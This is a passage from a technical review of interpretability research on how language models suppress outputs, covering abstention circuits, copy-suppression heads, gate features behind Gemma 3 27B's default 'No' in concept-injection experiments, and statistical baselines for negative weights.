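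They measured the choice at the first token of the reply:

margin = highest logit of any token that starts an answer − highest logit of any token that starts an abstention

On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, meaning its top answer token was about 26 times as likely as its top abstention token. Across the ten models, 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin. Nguyen and colleagues divided the margin among attention heads and MLP layers. The running total of their contributions favored answering until about 80% of the way through the network, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. On those questions, the total then turned sharply toward abstention.

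Strengthening the components labeled as promoting abstention made the models abstain more. At moderate strengths, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 30% to 20%, while refusals to answer answerable ones rose from 32% to 42%. Even with extreme strengthening, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

The labels are less clear than they sound, however. The researchers sorted components by how their effects differed between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they pushed the model toward answering or abstaining. Their rule puts a component in the abstention group if it favors answering more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, which is odd for a component that corrects the model on unanswerable questions. When they removed the components labeled as promoting commitment, far more abstentions turned into answers (31.7%) than answers into abstentions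 (3.4%), the opposite of what the label suggests. A component that pushes toward abstention no more strongly on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones would be closer to a default than to a correction.

The timing doesn't rule out the Haiku account either. The margin shows when components write to the output, but earlier layers may determine what they write. The entity features in Gemma 2 2B are in the middle layers, but they could affect refusals through components near the end. A "can't answer" feature also contributes nothing to the margin whether another feature has switched it off or it was never active.

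Both accounts have to explain why models so often fail to act on information in their activations. *Abstention Geometry*, a blog post about Llama 3.1 8B, reports that a simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy. Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, and the post's counts imply that it abstained slightly more often, 27% of the time, on the answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions are subjective or hypothetical, so the classifier may partly detect the type of question, and answering some of them is reasonable. The post includes no interventions, so it can't show whether the model uses the signal.

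### Evidence for an inhibitory link

The claim that features for known entities switch off refusals has the least support outside Haiku. The known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly in the original Gemma experiments, and Vicentino found that steering a single entity feature in Qwen3.6-27B did not make the model any better at declining when it should.

Vicentino also removed 200 top-ranked features from the Qwen model at once. If features for known entities suppress refusals, removing them should make the model refuse more often on known entities. Instead, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to zero, so the combined share of all other replies, including refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. The 200 features may include some for unfamiliar entities, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of known-entity features on refusals.

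The most direct attempt to repeat the Haiku experiment used open transcoders. Al-Qurashi, in *Entity-Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, built attribution graphs for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and the same sentence about Michael Batkin. The base model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan and 3.4% for Batkin. Al-Qurashi then turned on the 4,697 features that were active only for Jordan in the Batkin prompt, at twice their normal strength, which raised "basketball" to 12.5% and made it the top prediction.

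The experiment shows that features can transfer an answer from one name to another. It provides little evidence about inhibition, because features active only for Jordan probably include ones that promote "basketball" directly. It also could not have found a default refusal, since base models don't have one to suppress.

Two of Al-Qurashi's controls are evidence against a small shared set of known-entity features in the base model. Removing the 4,697 Jordan features lowered the probability of "basketball" by 30 points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by 29. Removing another 106 features, which were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented people, had almost no effect.

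The edge counts give no sign of extra inhibition in the Batkin graph. It had 43% more inhibitory edges (9.7 million against 6.8 million), but it also had more active features (7,035 against 5,804). The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so the additional features alone predict an increase of about 47%.

Galeone and colleagues offer a different argument against a close connection. In four models, the direction for detecting an invented entity was nearly perpendicular to the direction for producing a refusal, with cosine similarities between 0.12 and 0.20. Adding the first direction to the residual stream therefore adds little of the second, but the two could still be connected. A feature in an MLP layer can read one direction and write against a perpendicular one, and an inhibitory link of the kind proposed for Haiku would work this way.

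The exchanges in Gemma come closest to supporting an override. When Che and Li gave unknown entities the value of known ones along the Gemma direction, the gap in refusals between the two shrank by 61%. But familiarity and unfamiliarity are opposite ends of the same direction, so the change could have either added a signal that inhibits refusals or removed one that promotes them. Both would produce the same behavior, but only the first would match the inhibitory link in Haiku.

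Researchers could use Gemma 2 2B to test whether the known-entity feature inhibits the unknown-entity feature. This is possible because the known-entity feature is in layer 13 and the unknown-entity feature is in layer 15. They could set the known-entity feature to zero on a familiar name and check whether the unknown-entity feature becomes active. If it did, they could repeat the test while holding the unknown-entity feature off, to see whether any change in refusals depends on that feature.

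## Features behind a default "No" in Gemma 3 27B

Gemma 3 27B, a newer and larger Google model, provides the most detailed evidence outside Haiku that features can inhibit a default response. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the model's activations and asked whether it had noticed, a task unrelated to famous names. They traced its usual answer, "No", to a group of late features, which earlier features inhibit when the activations are disturbed.

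### Injecting a concept

The experiment comes from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept on about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

To make a vector for "bread", Macar and colleagues gave Gemma the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated nouns. They then added the vector at layer 37 (of 62) while the model responded to a different prompt:

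new stream = old stream + 4 × bread vector

This second prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The text is the same with and without an injection, so the model can tell the difference only from its activations.

The experiment covered 500 concepts, with 100 trials each. Another language model judged whether Gemma had claimed to detect a thought, and counted garbled replies as failures. The average detection rate was 38.2%, but Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 concepts never. It detected "garlic" in every trial and "silk" in none. With "irony", it denied noticing anything, then remarked that it felt a bit like a character in a philosophical joke, so the vector had evidently influenced the reply without causing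 Gemma to report a thought.

On control trials in the main experiment, Gemma never claimed to detect a thought. This 0% false positive rate holds only for the trial numbers used there, 1 to 10. For example, the words "Trial 30" reliably make Gemma report a thought about apples. False positives also increased when the prompt left out the explanation of injection or described what an injected thought might feel like.

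Detecting that a vector was added is harder to explain than naming its concept. Adding a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely anyway, but detection requires hundreds of unrelated vectors to produce the same answer, "Yes".

### More than one direction

One direction carries only some of the signal that Gemma uses to detect concept vectors. To test whether Gemma detects some vectors simply because they point in a direction that promotes "Yes", Macar and colleagues calculated the average difference between the vectors it often detected and those it rarely did. For the often-detected concepts, replacing the part of the vector along the direction of this difference with the corresponding part from a rarely detected concept lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything except that part lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%.

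In a second test, the researchers took pairs of often-detected concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected both the difference and its negative. If a vector works by pushing the model toward "Yes" along a straight line, its negative should push the model toward "No". Yet both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected concepts. The model must therefore have some way of responding to a disturbance in either direction.

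### The gates

To locate this response, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Layer 45 was also the only component whose output substantially raised detection when copied from a run with an injection into a run without one.

They then used transcoders to examine individual features, scoring each by direct logit attribution for how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No". They took the 200 features with the most negative scores as candidate "gates". The top gate, feature 9959 in layer 45 (L45 F9959), is active in ordinary text around an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO". In this experiment, it is most active when there is no injection, and its activation falls as the injection gets stronger in either direction,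 forming an upside-down V on a graph.

Injection seems to produce a "Yes" mainly by weakening "No". The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection, whether the researchers reset them in injected runs or copied their values into normal ones.

### The evidence carriers

A single feature can't produce the upside-down V by reading the injected vector directly. Suppose a gate has an input of 5 without an injection, and an injection of strength s subtracts s. The input is 1 at a strength of 4 but 9 at −4, so the gate becomes more active in one direction. Two earlier features can solve this if one responds to positive strengths, the other to negative ones, and both inhibit the gate:

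gate input = 5 − max(0, s) − max(0, −s)

Now the input is 1 at both 4 and −4. With more such pairs, the gate could respond to disturbances in many directions.

Macar and colleagues looked for features that could play this role and called them evidence carriers. A carrier had to become more active as the injection got stronger, show some correlation with detection and with naming the concept, and have a negative connection to the leading gates. They found about 441,000 carriers, roughly 7% of the transcoder features in layers 38 to 61. Some relate to particular concepts, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections or changes of topic in informal writing. Carriers are most common just after the injection, in layer 38, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

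For six concepts, the researchers returned the carriers to their normal values during an injection and measured the top gate. Its activation roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting only the strongest 5% of carriers still had a substantial effect, while resetting features with weak connections to the gate had almost none. The carriers therefore inhibit the gate feature, but they weaken it without switching it off.

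They also measured how each group affects the model's answers, using 100 of the concepts.

| | Gates (up to 200) | Evidence carriers (about 441,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with an injection | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| The same, with these features at their normal values | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Detection without an injection, with these features at their injected values | Up to 25.1% | About 10.5% |

For the second row, the researchers restored the gates to the higher activation they have without an injection, which brought back the "No". The paper calls this change "ablation", which can be confusing because deleting a feature that promotes "No" should make "Yes" more likely.

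The third row is the stronger evidence for the gates. When nothing was injected, setting the gates to the values they have during an injection was enough to make Gemma report a thought on up to a quarter of trials. This is still well below 39.5%, so other components must contribute too.

When the researchers started Gemma's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Restoring the gates lowered this rate only to 46.2%. Gemma can therefore have information about the concept and still answer "No".

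The top gate alone poorly predicts which concepts Gemma will detect. Its activation correlates at −0.851 with injection size but only −0.228 with detection, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in detection (0.228² ≈ 0.05). The carriers inhibit it even for "monuments", which Gemma never detected. Macar and colleagues suggest that detection fails when the gate remains too active, which fits the negative correlation but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A model using 4,500 features after the injection layer predicted 62% of the variation in detection rates, so the decision probably depends on many features together.

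### How training produces the default

Gemma's base model doesn't have this default "No". It reported detecting a thought on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of trials with an injection, so its reports didn't distinguish the two.

Macar and colleagues studied OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training, to find out when the ability appears. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, OLMo still gave many false alarms. After the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the better of two responses, false alarms fell to nearly zero and OLMo detected some of the injections.

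The researchers then trained the supervised version of OLMo themselves on 5,000 pairs, changing one thing at a time.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the better responses | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| DPO with better and worse reversed | −21.8 points |

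The contrast between good and bad responses evidently matters, and seeing only the good ones is not enough. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Training on pairs from a single domain, such as code or science, always improved on the supervised version, and most of the gain remained when any one domain was left out.

The link between preference training and the gates is less certain. The researchers traced the gates only in Gemma. Their own DPO training of its base model produced a gap of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished model, so Google's training must have added something else.

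It's also unclear whether preference training built the gates or strengthened features that already existed for saying "no". The paper's abstract describes the circuit as absent from base models, but its detailed results show that the top gate's upside-down V is "substantially weaker" there. Some of that weakness could come from the measurement, since the researchers used transcoders trained on the finished model for both versions. They also found no critical MLP layer in the base model, but no layer could be critical to detection in a model that can't detect injections.

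The gates appear to be separate from refusal, because they behave similarly in a version of Gemma that no longer refuses harmful requests.

### How similar this is to Haiku

The arrangement resembles the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The gates correspond to Haiku's "can't answer" features, and the evidence carriers to its known-answer features.

The evidence for Gemma is better in one respect, because the researchers moved the gates between values that the model reaches with and without an injection. The interventions in Haiku pushed features well outside their normal range. However, the injection in Gemma is artificial, whereas Haiku's default responds to ordinary questions.

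The inhibitors also differ. Haiku's known-answer features are few and share a clear subject, and recognizing a name is a good reason to attempt an answer. Gemma's evidence carriers are so numerous and varied that "evidence" may be too specific a word for what they have in common.

The direction that separates concepts Gemma often detects from those it rarely detects promotes words like "facts" and "knowledge" and suppresses words like "confused" and "ambiguous". Adding it to the model's activations on ordinary prompts makes replies more assertive and less cautious. Confident factual content may therefore help override a "No" in Gemma, much as a familiar name does in Haiku.

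Better detection of injections didn't make Gemma better at judging facts. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that raised detection by 75 points on new concepts, with no false alarms. On a test of recognizing hallucinations, the vector made almost no difference on two tasks and lowered accuracy by 3 points on a third. It also made Gemma worse at noticing when someone else had written part of its reply: the detection rate fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. Whatever the vector improves seems specific to detecting injections.

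### Objections to the circuit

Disturbing the model might make it say "Yes" to any question. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Victor Godet on Mistral 22B, in which injections raised "Yes" by a similar amount on the detection question and on questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" They argue that their own results are hard to reconcile with such a general bias. The tests with opposite directions rule out a single direction for "Yes". But the leading gates are active around "no" in all kinds of text, so lowering their activity could favor "Yes" on many questions, which might explain the general bias. Measuring the gates on control questions during an injection would help to test this.

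The researchers selected the gate features because they promote "No", so restoring them was likely to restore some of the model's tendency to answer "No". The result still shows that injection had lowered these features enough to affect that tendency.

The evidence for the carriers is weaker. About half of all features should have a negative connection to a given gate by chance, and the other criteria required only some correlation with detection and naming. Resetting 441,000 features may also remove much of the disturbance itself, which could explain why it lowered correct naming from 57.7% to 38.3%, a larger drop than restoring the gates caused. The experiment shows that these features carry the effects of the injection, but it gives little reason to think that each one detects anomalies.

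Even if the circuit detects anomalies, that may not be introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result when it had to choose between an injection and no injection, but it couldn't reliably distinguish injections from manipulative prompts when offered both as answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that models may be detecting that something is unusual, without monitoring their own states in particular. The circuit in Gemma is compatible with that, since the gates don't require the disturbance to come from inside the model.

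### Gates in other models

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided yes-or-no answers by injecting a concept at one of ten labeled positions in the prompt, or nowhere, and asking the model to name the position or answer "none". They read the answer from the logits, so they didn't need a second model to judge it. On concepts that each model had located well in earlier tests, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials. Guessing among the positions would give 10%. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the models' success.

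Zou and colleagues studied attention heads instead of MLP features. In each model, they found a set of 32 middle-layer heads, which they call gate heads, that affects whether the model reports an injection at all. One or two later heads, the router heads, help determine which position it names. They then combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' injection on about 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' injection on 3% to 5%.

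This supports the idea that deciding whether to report an injection is a separate step, but it doesn't show that the gate heads work by lifting a default "none". Removing the main components that the injection had added to these heads' outputs made the models report fewer positions, which would also happen if the heads instead added evidence for a report.

Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma 3 27B. That is compatible with Zou and colleagues' result, because Zou and colleagues selected heads that work as a group, and their task requires the model to locate the injection as well as notice it.

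In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found another sign that models can contain information they don't report. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost never reported an earlier injection, although its middle layers contained a signal of one. Accurate information in the prompt about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

Making a model more likely to report injected concepts doesn't always make its reports more accurate. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) added a direction that increased such reports in a model that processes both images and text. With one prompt, reports of injections rose from zero to 80% of trials, with only one false alarm on 12 neutral images. But with the study's standard prompt, the same direction raised false alarms to 83%.

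It remains unclear what Gemma's circuit does without an injection. Lindsey notes that models never encounter injections in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for another purpose. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, give a reason not to assume that the same mechanism handles natural signals. They trained models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. Some attention heads attended more to the relevant token when the researchers pushed the neuron's value far up or down. Gemma's gates also respond to changes in both directions, but with the opposite sign. The heads that mattered most for reporting these artificial values only partly overlapped with those that mattered most for natural ones.

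## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. "Removing" covers several operations: researchers ablated the heads, pushed Haiku's features to negative values, and reset Gemma's features to the values they have without an injection.

| Case | What is lowered | Trigger | Component that lowers it | Targets | Origin | Effect of removing the suppressor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
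| Negative heads (GPT-2 small) | Logit of a word already in the text | Earlier layers predict that word | Two late attention heads | Almost any token | Pretraining | Copied words become more likely; average loss rises slightly | Strong for what they write, weaker for how they detect a prediction |
| S-inhibition heads (GPT-2 small) | Name movers' attention to the repeated name | A name occurs twice | Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 | A few later heads | Pretraining | The circuit barely separates the two names | Strong, but for one kind of sentence |
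| Late suppression neurons and features (GPT-2, Haiku) | Logits of particular tokens | One of those tokens is likely | MLP neurons, or features that stand in for them | A fixed set of tokens each | Pretraining for the neurons, unknown for the features | Unknown for Haiku | Good for what they write, weak for why |
| Known-entity features (Haiku) | "Can't answer" and unknown-name features | A familiar name | Features for known entities and answers | Two small groups of features | Recognition probably from pretraining, link to refusal from post-training | Haiku hedges or gives a garbled answer | Moderate: few prompts, very large interventions |
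| "No" gates (Gemma 3 27B) | Features that promote "No" | An injected concept | About 441,000 earlier features | Up to 200 gates | Mostly post-training | Detection falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | Good for the gates, weaker for the features that inhibit them |

### What sets the suppression off

L10H7 lowers the logit of "love" because earlier layers are already predicting "love", so the prediction that triggers copy suppression is also the one the head lowers. Haiku's known-answer features override a default by lowering the "can't answer" features, but they respond to separate evidence, namely that the question is about Michael Jordan.

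These two arrangements behave differently as the target gets stronger. In copy suppression, if a later head subtracts 40% of what earlier layers add to a word's logit, an addition of 5 shrinks to 3 and an addition of 10 shrinks to 6. The head subtracts more from strong predictions than from weak ones, but it never reverses them. In the override, separate evidence can turn a default feature off, but not if the default is too strong. If the default's input is 5 and the evidence contributes −6, the total is −1 and the feature is off. If the input were 10, the same evidence would leave the feature on at 4.

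Part of this difference follows from the order of the layers. L10H7 is near the end of the network, so it can read what earlier layers predict and still change the logits. A feature can only inhibit features that come after it, so it can't respond to the activation it lowers, though it could respond to its target's inputs. If the known-answer features respond to those inputs, they should be active whenever the conversation format activates the "can't answer" default. They were inactive on the Josh Batson prompt, so they seem to respond to the name.

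Lindsey and colleagues borrow some of biologists' terms for these arrangements. In a feedforward loop, one part affects another both directly and through a third. The loop is coherent if both routes have the same sign. For example, Haiku's features for Texas raise the logit of "Austin" both directly and through features that promote "Austin".

By this definition, the override in Haiku is coherent too. The known-answer features lower the "can't answer" features both directly and by inhibiting the unknown-name features that would raise them. Copy suppression in GPT-2 is an incoherent loop, because the components that copy "love" raise its logit directly but also lower it through L10H7, which partly cancels the direct effect.

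The effects on the answer also differ. Negative heads lower the probability GPT-2 assigns to a word, S-inhibition heads change which name it copies, and known-answer features let a model answer.

### One principle: correcting cheap defaults

One could read all these cases as corrections of overconfident defaults. Copying a recent word, declining to answer and saying "No" all require little information about the question at hand. McDougall and colleagues describe a single case of this pattern when they say that L10H7 suppresses naive copying, as do Lindsey and colleagues when they describe defaults that contrary evidence can override.

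If the principle is right, a model should learn its defaults before it learns to correct them. A model that has learned to copy but not yet to suppress should do worse than chance wherever copying gives the wrong answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a dip below chance during language model training, as well as suppressing heads in fully trained models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

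These heads attend to the second mention of a repeated word. Replacing the first layer's output with output from a matched control prompt reduced this attention from 0.93 to 0.68 in the smallest model, from 0.34 to 0.16 in the middle one and from 0.53 to 0.28 in the largest. Changing only the first layer's direct input to the heads had essentially no effect, so the information must reach them through other components. The suppression builds on earlier computation, as the principle predicts, but so does almost everything else in the later layers.

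The word "overconfident" is harder to defend, because Haiku's default is to decline, which is too cautious for a question about Michael Jordan. The weaker claim that specific information corrects general guesses leaves out the best-understood suppressor, L10H7, which needs no specific information about the proverb to lower "love". It is also too broad, since it includes cases where models refine a general guess by adding support for the right answer, as when features for Texas turn "some capital" into "Austin".

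A model could process "not" by working out the affirmative answer and then suppressing it, or by constructing the negated answer directly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that models do both but rely more on construction. The researchers scored each component by how far it moved the output toward the negated answer and away from the affirmative one. MLP layers tended to score highly, while attention in the middle layers suppressed the affirmative answer only weakly.

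That score alone can't distinguish construction from suppression, because raising one answer affects it the same way as lowering the other. The researchers also examined individual features, but some had no clear meaning, and in other cases the autoencoder's error accounted for the whole effect. The finding still poses a problem for a universal principle, because even a task that seems to call for suppression relies more on something else.

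Removing suppression can do severe damage even if a model doesn't need it, as work on a different kind of language model shows. A Backpack model gives each word several "sense" vectors and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them, normally with no negative weights. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) subtracts one set of weights from another, which lets a sense count against a prediction.

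In the trained models, 45% of the total weight was negative. Removing the subtraction from these models raised perplexity (e to the power of the average loss) from 23.5 to 350 at 70 million parameters, from 23.2 to 252 at 170 million, and from 20.0 to 376 at 350 million. Loss rose by 2.4 to 2.9 nats. But a model trained without the subtraction was only about 1 point of perplexity worse, or roughly 0.05 nats.

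The rest of the model had adapted to the subtraction during training, so removing it afterwards broke the model. The same could be true of the S-inhibition heads, whose removal nearly eliminates the circuit's preference for the right name. The comparison is limited, however, because a sense vector can lower a word's logit even when its weight is positive, so the model trained without negative weights could still suppress words.

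### A few recurring types

On a more modest reading, the cases fall into three types: calibration, selection by attention, and overriding a default. Negative heads, suppression neurons and confidence reduction features would belong to calibration, because they make likely tokens less likely. The S-inhibition heads select what later heads copy. Haiku's known-answer features and Gemma's evidence carriers override defaults.

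Lindsey and colleagues make part of this division themselves. Their list of structures that recur in Haiku's attribution graphs has separate entries for default circuits and confidence reduction features. McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression a "motif", which also implies a recurring pattern.

The types should also behave differently. If a prediction gets stronger, a calibrating component should suppress it more, as L10H7 does when the name movers' signal grows. If a default gets stronger, the separate evidence against it should stay the same. The effect of selection by attention should depend on what the later heads copy, so the same change in attention could raise the right answer in one task and a wrong one in another.

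Still, the types overlap. L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium directly suppresses a token, like L10H7, but that token is the wrong name, so the head helps select an answer. L12H3 in the same model both lowers tokens and redirects later heads. Knowing what a component lowers is therefore not enough to tell what its suppression is for.

The confidence reduction feature for "rabbit" is also hard to classify. Lindsey and colleagues note that it lowers the logit of "rabbit" but raises those of tokens such as "ra" and "bit", from which the model could spell the same word. The feature might therefore shift probability between ways of writing "rabbit" rather than make the rhyme less likely. Testing this would require comparing the total probability of all the spellings before and after removing the feature.

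Three types may also be too few, because some cases look like competition between alternatives. In an image model, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature for "dog" that seems to suppress features for cats. Similarly, in Haiku's response to the request about bleach and ammonia, features for refusing inhibit features for warning the user. The losing response in Haiku could be called a default, but nothing indicates that a cat is the default in a picture of a dog.

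Suppression can also make a feature more selective. *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a feature that is active mainly on line breaks in blocks of code. The feature's input from attention indicates that the text is code, but this input is similar on line breaks, spaces and other whitespace. Spaces and other whitespace have strong negative weights to the feature, so it needs much more input from attention to activate on them. The positive weight from the line break is small and doesn't explain the feature's selectivity without these negative weights.

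*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* makes a similar argument about vision. It argues that explaining an image feature only by the parts that activate it, such as describing a rabbit detector as a combination of ear, eye and leg detectors, is incomplete because it leaves out inhibition. On this view, suppression helps define what a feature detects, even when there is no default or overconfident answer to suppress.

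Cases within a type may differ too. Haiku's "can't answer" default and Gemma's "No" look alike, and Gemma's post-training connects refusing with denying that it noticed anything. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the direction that controls refusals raised Gemma's detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%. But the leading gate still responded as usual. Something associated with refusal therefore suppresses detection without depending on that gate, which suggests that at least two mechanisms contribute to Gemma's "No".

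### Why minus signs need a baseline

It is also possible that the cases have nothing in common except that their contributions are negative. Networks have both positive and negative weights, so many contributions would be negative even if training had never produced a suppression mechanism. *Diverse visual feature selectivity* notes that about half the learned weights in a typical deep network are negative.

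Some of these negative weights are necessary because a unit's activation can't go below zero. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a study of an image classifier, reports that the classifier's edge-detecting filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. A single unit with no negative activations can't signal both a change from dark to light and a change from light to dark, so each filter in a pair can respond to one of them. The negative weights help represent a quantity that has two directions, rather than correct a default.

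Superposition adds more. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used small networks that compress many features into fewer dimensions and then try to recover them. In one familiar solution, five features share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, if their vectors have length 1:

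- For each of the two nearest features, the angle is 72° and the weight is 0.31.
- For each of the two others, the angle is 144° and the weight is −0.81.

The network is trained only to reproduce its input, yet half of the weights between different features are negative, and the negative ones are larger in magnitude. When one feature is active, the positive weights can wrongly activate some of the other features. The negative weights push the rest below zero, where the activation function removes the error. Training can therefore favor negative weights just because they cause less error.

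Olah and colleagues also trained a network on two sets of 100 features, where the two sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them and included very large negative values. In a language model, weights like these could look like perfect inhibition even though there was nothing to inhibit.

Comparing networks trained from different random starts may help distinguish real inhibition from interference. In the simpler toy model, the weights that mattered were consistently positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were independent of those in the other. In a language model, an inhibitory connection that reappeared after retraining would be less likely to be an accident. This wouldn't be conclusive, though, because interference can also form regular patterns.

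Measuring the effects of connections is better than counting weights, but the share of the effect that comes from negative connections still needs interpretation. Turner and colleagues expanded a one-layer transformer's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. They estimated how much removing each connection would change the model's predictions. The estimated effects totaled 3.62 for positive connections and 1.59 for negative ones, so negative connections accounted for about 31% of the total.

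That figure may understate output suppression. For a connection that adds an amount a to the logit of a token with probability p, the estimate is:

effect ≈ ½ × a² × p(1 − p), averaged over the text

The formula uses the token's probability after the connection has acted. Suppose a connection of −5 lowers a token's probability from 50% to 0.7%. The formula gives 0.08, but removing the connection would change the distribution by 0.65 in KL divergence. Successful suppression makes its target unlikely, so the formula gives the target little weight. Attribution graphs have a similar problem with features that inhibition has switched off. Turner and colleagues avoid the second problem by recalculating whether a feature would be active without the connection.

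Even the direction of a reported effect can be misleading, because authors label it differently. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells, by removing one feature at a time and measuring the change in later features. The main Geneformer experiment covered 120 source features and found 52,116 sizeable effects, 80.1% of which Kendiukhov labels "inhibitory".

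The paper calls an effect "inhibitory" when removing the first feature lowered the second. This means the first feature had been supporting the second, which most researchers would call excitation. In the remaining 19.9%, which the paper calls "excitatory", the first feature had been suppressing the second. If the labels are swapped, the paper's headline range of 65% to 89% inhibitory effects becomes roughly 11% to 35%.

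The term "suppressors" in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* can cause a similar but smaller confusion. It refers to features that strengthen the "No" gate. These features suppress the model's report of an injection, but they raise the activation of the feature they act on.

| Source | What the researchers measured | Negative share, with labels aligned |
|---|---|---|
| *Diverse visual feature selectivity* | Learned weights in a typical deep network | About 50% |
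| *Differential Backpack Language Models* | Total weight given to word senses | 45% |
| Turner and colleagues | Estimated effect on predictions | 31% |
| Kendiukhov, scGPT | Effects of removing features | 34.5% |
| Kendiukhov, Geneformer, main experiment | Effects of removing features | 19.9% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models by how much they rely on suppression, because they measure different quantities. They show that a large negative share is normal, so finding that 30% of an attribution graph's edges are inhibitory would not be evidence of a special mechanism.

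Research on gene networks offers a better test. *Edge usage, motifs and regulatory logic for cell cycling genetic networks* (2013) defines a motif strictly, as a pattern that occurs more often than it would at random. The researchers compare each network with shuffled versions in which every node keeps its original numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. In the yeast networks they examined, pairs of nodes that inhibit each other were strongly overrepresented compared with simulated networks.

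The signs of the connections should also be compared with a baseline. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (2020) found about three activating connections for every inhibitory one in published models of gene regulation. If signs were assigned at random in that ratio, 42% of feedforward loops would have three activating connections (0.75³). Each arrangement with one inhibitory connection would account for 14% of loops, each with two for 4.7%, and the arrangement with three for 1.6%. Yet loops with three inhibitory connections were much more common than two of the three arrangements with only one.

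Haiku's override is a loop with two inhibitory connections and one activating connection. To show that it is a motif in the strict sense, researchers would have to count such loops across many attribution graphs and compare the counts with those from shuffled graphs. The shuffled graphs should keep the same layer order, number of connections and proportion of negative connections. The count would also have to include inactive features, since the strongest inhibition turns its targets off. Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku's default circuits from individual examples, which show that such loops exist but not that they are unusually common.

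The strongest cases have evidence that chance is unlikely to explain. For 84.70% of GPT-2's vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten it lowers most. Since the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, a head with no relation to the attended token would do this about 0.02% of the time. Setting Gemma's gates to the values they take under injection is sometimes enough to make the model report a thought, which shouldn't happen if their weights were incidental. The confidence reduction features have no comparable baseline, and with 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder, some will suppress the next token by chance.

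### Lowering one logit or raising the rest

The sign of a contribution to the logits depends partly on how it is described. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so lowering one token's logit by c has the same effect on the model's predictions as raising all the others by c.

How much the other tokens gain depends on how likely the lowered token was. As Turner and colleagues' derivation implies, lowering a token with probability p by c multiplies every other token's probability by

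1 / [1 − p(1 − exp(−c))]

Lowering a token's logit by 1 makes every other token 2.3 times as likely if the suppressed token had a probability of 0.9, but only 0.6% more likely if it had a probability of 0.01. This is why suppressing a leading candidate can look like promoting the alternatives.

"Suppression" is still the more useful description for a whole vocabulary, where each token's change can be measured relative to the average change. If L10H7 lowers the logit for "love" by 1 and leaves the other 50,256 tokens alone, the relative change is almost exactly −1 for "love" and 0.00002 for each of the others. Saying that the head suppresses one word is much simpler than saying that it promotes 50,256.

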